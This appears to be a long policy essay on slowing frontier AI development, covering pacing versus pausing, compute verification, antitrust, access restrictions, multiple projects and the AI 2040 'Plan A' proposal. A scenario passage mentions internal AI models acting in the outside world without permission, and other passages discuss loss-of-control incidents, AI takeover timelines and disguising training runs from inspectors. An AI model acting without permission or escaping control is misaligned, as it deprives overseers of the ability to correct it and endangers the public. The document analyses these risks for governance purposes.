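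In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are within a year or two of knowing with confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to it.

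Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he values the benefits, and he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this last point more than he argues for it. That point is the central disagreement. If alignment needs one or two more years of work, pacing could be enough, but if it needs ten, a pace that still feels fast will only postpone the disaster.

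A pause has drawbacks that pacing might avoid. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. He compares pacing to "flattening the curve" in an epidemic. Development would speed up when security and institutions are coping and slow down when they are not. He complains that nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice. He expects governments to try it anyway, perhaps after another loss-of-control incident, and to adopt a flawed version if no better one is ready.

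People who want AI to advance quickly also have a reason to favour pacing. As *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) puts it, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In a hypothetical case where AI advances by 10 units a year, it gains 100 in a decade. If an accident led governments to halt it for four years, the total would fall to 60. A steadier 7 units a year, with no accident, would bring 70. In this example, the slower path leads to more progress if it prevents the accident and the halt would have lasted more than three years.

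Accidents vary in how much they harm the rest of an industry. The accident at Three Mile Island set back the whole American nuclear industry, whereas Waymo kept expanding after its rivals' accidents. Steadiness therefore helps a company most if the public would blame the whole industry for one company's accident, and it helps only if the company's rivals are careful too.

### Competitors who do not join

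American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay "substantial" for this reason. A company that delayed each model by six weeks would lose a three-month lead in two generations. Its restraint might then do little for safety, because a less cautious company would be building the most capable model.

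Endorsements are not binding. Google DeepMind's chief had supported the September essay, but the day before Part 2 appeared, the company credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Amodei argues that Anthropic can still influence its rivals by example. He says that when new employees chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and tell this to the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

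Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He is among those who want OpenAI and Anthropic to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, a position the writer Scott Alexander opposes. A unilateral stop would remove one developer's research from the race, but most of its effect would depend on whether it frightened governments into acting. Their response is hard to predict, and a company could try this only once.

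The same problem arises between the United States and China. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic's six-week delay equals between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If all American companies slowed down by a year, they would lose the entire lead unless Chinese companies also slowed down or chip export controls held them back.

Amodei wants both export controls and talks with Beijing. The controls could lengthen the American lead and so make a slowdown safer, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the United States wants restraint for everyone. Lifland thinks an American pause would show China that Washington was serious, which might make a deal easier. But pausing would be a risky way to test this, since China might not respond. *the limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's earlier proposals for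 relying on allies. It calls for a United Nations process to design ways of verifying limits on frontier AI, drawing on past arms control between states that did not trust each other.

### Verification

Large training runs are the easiest target because they need enormous datacentres, which are hard to hide. Inspectors would find it harder to tell what the chips inside are doing. Training changes a model's internal numbers, and inference runs the finished model to answer questions. Both use the same chips for similar calculations, and Barak warns that a developer might disguise training as inference. He also thinks inspectors would struggle to separate alignment research from capability research. This affects Anthropic's waiting period, because a safety team that uses a new model to make the next one more reliable may also make it more useful.

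Inspectors could check a datacentre by sampling. Suppose a company must log every job, and inspectors rerun 50 randomly chosen jobs to see whether each matches its log entry. If 5 per cent of the entries are false, the chance that all 50 jobs match is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8 per cent, so the inspectors would probably catch the company. If only 1 per cent are false, they would miss the deception 61 per cent of the time, and they would have to rerun about 255 jobs to reduce that to 8 per cent. Sampling also would not detect a datacentre that the company or government never declared.

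Verification therefore works best for rules about large amounts of computing. A secret project with a few thousand chips might escape detection, and such a project would matter more each year as the cost of a given ability fell. Barak also fears that very intrusive checks would concentrate power in whoever ran them. He was pleasantly surprised by the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, which combines a slowdown with complete transparency about research and wide access to AI. Under such a plan, rival companies and independent scientists could do some of the checking.

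### Antitrust law

A company can slow down on its own, but competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust laws, which forbid agreements that restrict competition. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes the first legal test. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued the four companies, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

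American courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement, and rivals do not break the law just by acting alike, so the public endorsements are weak evidence by themselves. A joint schedule of training delays, which is closer to what Amodei's second step would need, would be much riskier legally. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* that most of the antitrust experts it had asked opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from regulators.

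The experts' caution is understandable, because an exemption for safety talks could also cover talks about prices or keeping newcomers out. A law setting the same waiting period for every frontier company would largely avoid the problem, since each company would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with its rivals. In the meantime, regulators' guidance could help by stating which exchanges are legally safe, such as warnings about a newly discovered way to misuse a model.

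### The end of a pause

A pause that covers only some activities can intensify competition in the others. Barak expects that companies barred from training new models but still allowed to sell existing ones would fight for customers before the pause ended. Governments and companies might also push their research as close as possible to the rules' threshold, so that they could cross it the day the pause lifts.

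During a pause on large training runs, companies would keep accumulating chips unless the pause covered those too. If a company's computing power grew 2.5-fold during a one-year pause, a training run that would have taken 12 months beforehand would take about five months afterward. Better algorithms from continued research could shorten that further. AI progress would then be unusually fast in the year after the pause. To avoid this, the rules could raise the permitted size of training runs in steps instead of removing the limit all at once.

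### Self-interest and wasted time

Several critics think the companies have the wrong motives for calling for a slowdown. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that Amodei's September essay made a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the companies may be sincere but thinks slower progress at the frontier would also benefit them strategically by giving them time to close gaps that open when models advance too fast. A slowdown could also entrench the companies already in the lead.

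In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf's main objection is to self-regulation, since no government penalties backed the evaluators Amodei proposed.

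Part 2 partly answers this objection by proposing mandatory tests and agencies that can block a model. But Anthropic's own measures remain voluntary, so the company can abandon them. Its shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day it announced the delay. This is only weak evidence that restraint costs the company little, because *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, which could also explain the rise. A proposal that benefits the person who makes it can still be right, but it deserves more trust if somebody else sets and enforces the thresholds.

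Smith has become increasingly sceptical of centring the debate on whether to slow AI to prevent an intelligence explosion. Barak has a more specific worry, that the extra time would be wasted. Companies can answer this better than governments can, because the 18,000 repairs and the transfer of staff are concrete uses of a delay, although fixing a company's computers does not solve alignment. Legislatures have no comparable list. A slowdown would be easier to defend if each extension came with named tasks, such as a working incident register or a tested way to suspend a faulty model, and a deadline for officials to finish them.

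### What has happened since

More than 100 protesters gathered at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A week earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop further development of the most advanced models. As Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' leaders. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also faced a separate lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down. A court may hesitate to use a consumer law to decide whether frontier AI development should stop, but either case could force companies to disclose what they knew about the risks.

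International statements have been less ambitious. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within twelve months, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). That would be quick for a treaty, but the period covered by Christiano's estimate for a possible takeover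 ends at about the same time.

METR's assessment of Anthropic's models and OpenAI's pretraining data both show that AI progress had accelerated by the end of November 2026. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, and the company later said that it had.

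These measurements mostly cover the months before the companies' restraints took effect, so they can't show whether the restraints work. Anthropic's postponed training run will start in January at the earliest, and any effect on its models would appear later in 2027. Even then, a slowdown might be hard to recognise, because capabilities could still be improving faster than in 2025. Evaluators would need to compare actual progress with the company's forecast of progress without the delay, and the company would have to write down that forecast before the run begins.

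## When avoiding one outcome makes another more likely

A slowdown can make AI safer and still help a few companies dominate it. If the rules let only today's leading developers train frontier models, testers gain more time, but those developers face no new competitors in the meantime. Many other protections have similar side effects because they change who can use AI and who supervises its use.

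*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* places many of these conflicts on an axis from control to distribution. Control means limiting frontier models to governments or trusted users, keeping research secret and restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. Distribution means giving many people strong AI and making its use inside governments and laboratories more transparent. Fear of terrorism pushes policy towards control, and fear of dictatorship pushes it towards distribution. Barak thinks neither extreme would end well. He is particularly worried about concentrated power, so he would limit restrictions to specific, measurable dangers.

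### Who gets access to dangerous models

Restricting access to a dangerous model reduces the chance that someone will misuse it. Suppose a model would allow any user to kill thousands of people, and one user in a million would try in a given year. The chance of an attempt that year is about 1 per cent if 10,000 people can use the model, and an attempt is almost certain if 10 million can. But restricting access also gives those 10,000 people, or whoever commands them, an ability that nobody else can match, and exclusive access is one of the main risk factors for a coup.

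Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of this conflict in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Governments today can't stop every determined criminal, states can't reliably cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that somebody would use the bomb. Bostrom concludes that a civilisation in that position would need either far better policing and global governance or some way to avoid ever inventing the technology.

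In the extreme form of policing Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would intervene whenever someone seemed to be building the weapon. He presents this as something a vulnerable world might need, not as a policy for today, and acknowledges that it could make a tyranny much harder to remove. His hypothesis doesn't establish that a black ball exists. AI can also strengthen defences, so Toner's adaptation buffer is a milder answer. It would mean restricting a capability while people install protection against it, then letting it spread. This works unless the defence takes longer to build than the buffer lasts, or no defence is possible.

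Barak also argues for wide access on the grounds that a developer that trusts a model with internal research and national security, the riskiest uses, should be able to build safeguards good enough for the public. He concedes that a model with a billion users faces different attacks from one inside a laboratory. His argument supports selling access through a monitored service much more than publishing the model itself, since anyone who downloads a model can usually strip out its safeguards.

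Open models may also spread power less than their supporters hope. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, part of a longer essay against building AI that could replace people, points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems, although free ones have existed for years. It proposes centralising the risks of AI and decentralising the rewards. Governments or nonprofits would run some AI services for the public, and people would have AI assistants legally required to put their users' interests first. This would protect people well against exploitative companies, but less well against a government that seized the central systems, because whoever runs a service can alter it or switch it off.

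### Slowdowns that favour leaders or rivals

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, only the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 count as nuclear powers. Barak fears that a pause could entrench the leading AI companies in the same way. He thinks the treaty was worthwhile despite this, but AI has many more peaceful uses than nuclear weapons, so shutting others out would do more harm.

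Whether a slowdown entrenches the leading company depends on what it limits. Suppose that company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability, and a rival's scores 60 and improves by 20 points a year. A ban on all training would keep the gap at 40 while it lasted, but a ceiling of 100 would let the rival catch up in two years. The ceiling is therefore much better for competition than the ban, but worse for security, because more companies would have models at that level that someone could steal or misuse.

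A slowdown can also favour a country that doesn't take part. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If every government believed the threat, none would gain much by racing ahead, and slowing down would be less dangerous. But a state might mistake an ordinary datacentre for a bid for dominance, and sabotage could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Mutual restraint is safer if it holds, but it gives a government less protection if a rival cheats.

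### One project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined a different form of control, in which the United States merges its frontier AI companies into one project. The companies would no longer cut corners to beat each other, and the project could pause without falling behind a domestic rival. But there would also be no rival to check the power of whoever ran it, and China might see the merger as a bid for dominance and speed up. Security could improve or worsen, because a government could protect one project better but spies would have more reason to steal from it. Hadshar and Davidson lean against merging, mainly because of the danger of concentrating power.

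Having more AI projects raises the risk of a major accident but can make it harder for one person to seize power. Suppose there are five independent projects, each with a 5 per cent chance of a disastrous failure. The chance that at least one fails is 23 per cent, while the chance that all five fail is about one in three million. One failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe if it lets a model escape human control, so fewer projects are safer against accidents. But if someone who wants to rule the country captures one project, the other four could still resist. Real projects are not independent, because one president or one security flaw could affect them all. The other projects could also do little to resist if the captured one is far ahead.

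An international project might make coordination easier while keeping some checks on power. Forethought has suggested learning from Intelsat, a consortium that governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States began with a majority of the votes, and its share shrank as other countries joined. But the country hosting an AI project's datacentres could seize them, so votes would restrain it only if its partners could enforce the results. Placing datacentres in several countries would help, but would make the project somewhat less efficient and secure.

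### Support that creates dependence

A worker who offends an employer can look for another job, but someone who lives on a government payment has no other payer to turn to. If most people depended on one payment, a ruler could discourage protest without cutting anyone off, because people would fear losing it. The best protection is to give people property instead of an allowance. A government could put shares in accounts that people own, write the payment formula into law and spread the money across several independent funds. These measures would protect people only as far as courts enforced them.

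Paying for support out of AI profits creates a further conflict, because a pause to fix a dangerous model would then cut household incomes. Voters who might otherwise favour a pause would have a reason to oppose it. A reserve equal to a year of payments would weaken that reason, and would cost about $400 billion in the earlier example of ten million displaced workers.

Fast growth raises tax revenue that can support workers who lose their jobs, but the automation behind that growth usually puts them out of work before the revenue arrives. A government that sets up the payments and taxes in advance can accept faster growth with less hardship. It can also slow the uses of AI that replace many workers while leaving medical research alone, although it would then lose some of the revenue.

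### How moderate failures combine

In Barak's "hot mess" scenario, job losses lead by stages to a first strike between the United States and China, with no single catastrophe before that last step. A reasonable government or company might make most of the choices along the way. When voters turn against AI over lost jobs, datacentre construction slows and companies ration computing power. Access to AI then becomes more unequal, because a bank can still buy the best AI while a town council may not be able to. Early income support could keep job losses from having this effect. Barak also thinks public opinion would improve if people saw AI bring tangible benefits.

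The shortage of computing power also makes the US government's response to the terrorist attack more sweeping, because the government bars new models from general release partly to keep computing power for itself. A government with the legal power to suspend one model or one type of use could respond more narrowly.

Once frontier AI is used only inside the organisations that develop it, outsiders hear rumours about what it can do. The rumours become credible when one or two internal models act in the outside world without permission. Evaluators embedded in these organisations could publish what the models can actually do, but only if the government let them during a security scare.

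China responds by turning away from open models and starting a secret programme. Barak compares the mood to the race for the hydrogen bomb, in which each side acted out of fear of the other. Officials in Beijing could see an American restriction aimed at terrorists as preparation for dominance. Inspections might reassure both sides, but they are much harder to agree on once both programmes are secret.

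The final step depends on one side believing that its lead is temporary. A side that expects its rival to catch up is tempted to strike first, while one with a permanent lead could wait. Barak sees a similar temptation for existing nuclear powers, which might use their weapons before AI-based defences make them useless.

Any one chain like this is unlikely. If each of six steps has a 60 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all six happening is less than 5 per cent. But other chains could end just as badly. With 20 independent chains, the chance that at least one completes would be about 62 per cent. Cutting the chance of each step from 60 to 50 per cent would reduce that to 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real chains share steps, so the true risk could be much lower. Shared steps also make prevention easier, because a government that avoids a panicked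 ban on new models interrupts every chain that includes such a ban.

RAND, an American research organisation, has used games to prepare for combined failures. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption from advanced AI. Participants worked out what they would need if social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control collapsed in the same period. Such games can't show how likely this scenario is, but they can reveal when two agencies are counting on the same staff or computing power in an emergency.

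### A worked decision

The following table compares three policies over ten years. All the probabilities are invented. Restricting access means that only governments and approved users get frontier models. Wide release means that almost anyone can use them. The third policy is a slowdown in which several countries and independent bodies share oversight.

| Chance of each outcome (invented) | Restrict access | Release widely | Slow down with shared oversight |
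|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Economic collapse | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Major safety incident | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Change that is too rapid | 20% | 40% | 15% |

A policy's score is the sum of its percentages, each multiplied by the weight of that outcome. A lower score is better. If every outcome has a weight of 1, restricting access scores 10 + 5 + 10 + 20 = 45. The next table shows how the scores change with different assumptions, each building on the one above it.

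| Assumption | Restrict | Release | Slow down | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes count equally | 45 | 72 | 40 | Slow down |
| Power concentration counts ten times as much, because nobody can reverse it | 135 | 90 | 94 | Release |
| One safety incident in ten is also irreversible and counts ten times as much | 144 | 112.5 | 107.5 | Slow down |
| The chance of power concentration in the slowdown is 7%, not 6% | 144 | 112.5 | 117.5 | Release |

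Giving irreversible harm more weight moves wide release from last place to first. The slowdown regains the lead once the weights also reflect that some safety incidents, such as loss of control, are irreversible. A difference of one percentage point in the estimated chance of a seizure of power would then reverse the order again, and nobody can estimate that chance so precisely. With equal weights, restricting access would come first if rivals outside the agreement raised the slowdown's chance of a safety incident from 15 to 21 per cent.

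The table leaves out the benefits people lose, such as new medicines that are delayed. With equal weights, the slowdown leads by only 5 points, so restriction would score higher if counting those losses took more than 5 points off the slowdown's score. The table also treats the four outcomes as separate, although the "hot mess" scenario depends on one leading to another. The scores are therefore more useful for identifying which assumptions matter than for choosing a policy.

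### Ways to decide

One way to avoid fragile scores is to rank the options by their chance of irreversible harm and consider everything else only to break a tie. If one safety incident in ten is irreversible, as the table assumes, the total chance of irreversible harm is 11 per cent for restriction, 7.5 per cent for the slowdown and 4.5 per cent for release. Release would then rank first, despite its 25 per cent chance of a major safety incident. It would still rank first if the slowdown's chance of irreversible harm were 4.6 per cent, however many lives the slowdown saved by preventing reversible disasters.

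A limit on risk works better than strict priority. A government could rule out any policy with more than, say, an 8 per cent chance of irreversible harm, then choose the remaining policy with the lowest ordinary losses. That would exclude restriction and favour the slowdown. Setting the limit is still a political choice, because a limit of 5 per cent would exclude the slowdown too.

Weighing expected losses, as in the scores, uses all the available information and allows a large benefit to outweigh a tiny risk. But the probabilities are guesses, and many of them come from people with a stake in the answer. A company that wants to release a model can easily find reasons to put the risk at 2 per cent instead of 6. Anyone who uses this method should publish the guesses and show which ones would change the decision if they were wrong.

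A third approach is to keep options open until the facts are clearer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, describes RAND's proposal for a "Freedom of Action" strategy for the United States. RAND lists seven possible strategies. They include American dominance, joint development with China, a verified global moratorium, acceleration, and, if everything else fails, hardened settlements where some people might survive. The right choice depends on five uncertainties:

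- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably
- whether states can cooperate to restrain development
- whether one actor can gain a decisive lead
- whether a state can suppress other countries' programmes

A moratorium makes sense only if restraint is possible, and a bid for dominance makes sense only if a decisive lead is possible. *Analysis of global AI governance strategies* finds that the best strategy also depends on how much time is available and how difficult alignment is. Cooperation does best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. Seeking a national advantage becomes more viable when time is short and cooperation looks unlikely.

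RAND would therefore spend money now on what several strategies need, such as safety research, ways to monitor computing power and verify agreements, and emergency plans. To see why this can be worthwhile, take an invented example in which danger is equally likely to be near or far. Restraint loses 20 points if danger is near and 40 if it is far, because of missed benefits. Acceleration loses 100 if danger is near and 10 if it is far. A government that has to choose today should expect to lose 30 points with restraint and 55 with acceleration. If it could find out first, it would expect to lose only 15, which is 15 fewer than with restraint, so keeping both choices available is worth up to 15 points.

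The benefit is lost if an option expires before the answer is known. Inspection technology for datacentres might take one or two years to develop, so a government that hasn't started can't choose a verified slowdown in an emergency. Options can also interfere with each other. For example, preparations for American dominance would make China less willing to cooperate. Clark thinks current American policy mostly resembles acceleration, which he compares to upgrading a car's engine while spending nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a related approach, which is to prepare to avoid strategic disaster on any path rather than try to win the race or restrict its speed.

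Measures that help against several outcomes are the easiest to justify. Barak recommends safety research, stronger defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons, laws against AI surveillance and power grabs, and strong AI for oversight bodies. Safety research helps at both ends of his axis, because overseers also need AI they can trust. RAND expects resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from disruption, to become central to national survival if AI incidents spread through infrastructure, supply chains or labour markets.

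In the invented table, suppose better defences halved the chance of a major safety incident and AI-equipped oversight halved the chance of power concentration. With the weights from the third row of scores, restriction would score 84.5, release about 79 and the slowdown about 63. Even restriction, the worst of the three, would then do better than the best policy without these measures, which scored 107.5. A government that can't settle the argument about access could therefore do more good by improving its defences and oversight than by picking the best of the three policies.

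Some of these measures could make it easier to abuse or seize power. A system that scans purchases for signs of a biological weapon could also search for dissidents. Research that makes AI reliably obedient reduces the danger of an AI takeover but makes AI more useful to someone planning a coup. These are reasons to develop oversight at the same time as defence and alignment.

### AI 2040 Plan A

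AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a policy, "Plan A", meant to combine a slowdown with wide distribution, and tells a story of how it might work. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They make all AI research public and allow dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the frontier. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is one of the six people who wrote *AI 2040*.

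The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones through sales records and move them to datacentres that each side can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI systems are at about the level of the most gifted humans, and use those systems, under tight security, to work on alignment. People everywhere get access to the AI that the ceiling allows.

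Public research distinguishes Plan A from an ordinary slowdown. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls it the main mechanism for deciding on regulation, because governments can see a dangerous experiment and object to it. Openness also reduces entrenchment, since a trailing company can learn the leader's methods while the ceiling holds the leader back. In this respect, Plan A eases the conflict between control and distribution.

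The same openness could help someone outside the deal. The project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The whole stock is about 67 times as large as the untraced part, so if algorithms kept tripling in efficiency each year, as they have recently, the untraced chips could do after four years what the whole stock could do at the start. The estimate therefore depends on slowing algorithmic progress, which Plan A also tries to do.

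In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, one critic wanted to forbid researchers from publishing advances in AI, because an efficient enough algorithm might make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. Another participant replied that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly use it. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from terrorists but leave both governments free to cheat. Neither secrecy nor publication works well once a few scattered computers are enough to build dangerous AI, which is one reason Plan A doesn't try to delay superintelligence for much longer. Another reason, according to Alexander, is that arms control agreements tend to collapse, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years.

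Plan A enforces the deal through "mutually assured compute destruction". Each side can destroy the other's AI datacentres but would lose its own in return. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* objects that the plan has no other way to settle disagreements. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might argue for months about whether a training run is dangerous. A government that depended less on AI than its rival might also trigger the destruction to gain an advantage. One of the plan's authors replied that the arrangement would still be better than the present situation and invited better proposals.

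Another participant in that exchange argued that any plan for sharing power closely resembles one in which the people carrying it out keep the power. For example, two governments with inspectors in every large datacentre could agree to spy on everyone's use of AI. Plan A would also ban open models, although the author who replied thought it could work without the ban. He argued that several governments and many companies would be much less dangerous than a single dictator. That is a fair defence, but Plan A still moves the danger from a few companies towards a few governments. In the invented table, Plan A's success would depend on the figure for power concentration in the slowdown, and changing that figure by one percentage point reversed the ranking.

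Plan A would slow the arrival of superintelligence, but the economy and politics would still change faster than institutions can absorb. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the economy would still roughly double every year, and that only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s. Alexander describes a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. People would be rich, but almost everyone would depend on a payment that the government could change.

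Such growth would also strain the deal. If the American and Chinese economies started out equal, and the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year while China's grew by 100 per cent, the American economy would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years. Plan A confines the fastest growth to special zones that all parties monitor. That gives each side some protection, but the governments would have to keep agreeing on how much growth to allow in each zone.

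The United States and China may never reach the first agreement. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most likely to attract China, such as access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. The plan's supporters expect both countries' fear of losing control of AI to overcome these objections. A serious incident might make that more likely, but it might also cause the panic and secrecy in Barak's scenario.

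Plan A's problems are visible partly because the plan is worked out year by year. In the post *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) points out that nobody has publicly tested rival plans in nearly as much depth. He would like others to write equally concrete scenarios for those plans, which would show where each one trades one danger for another.
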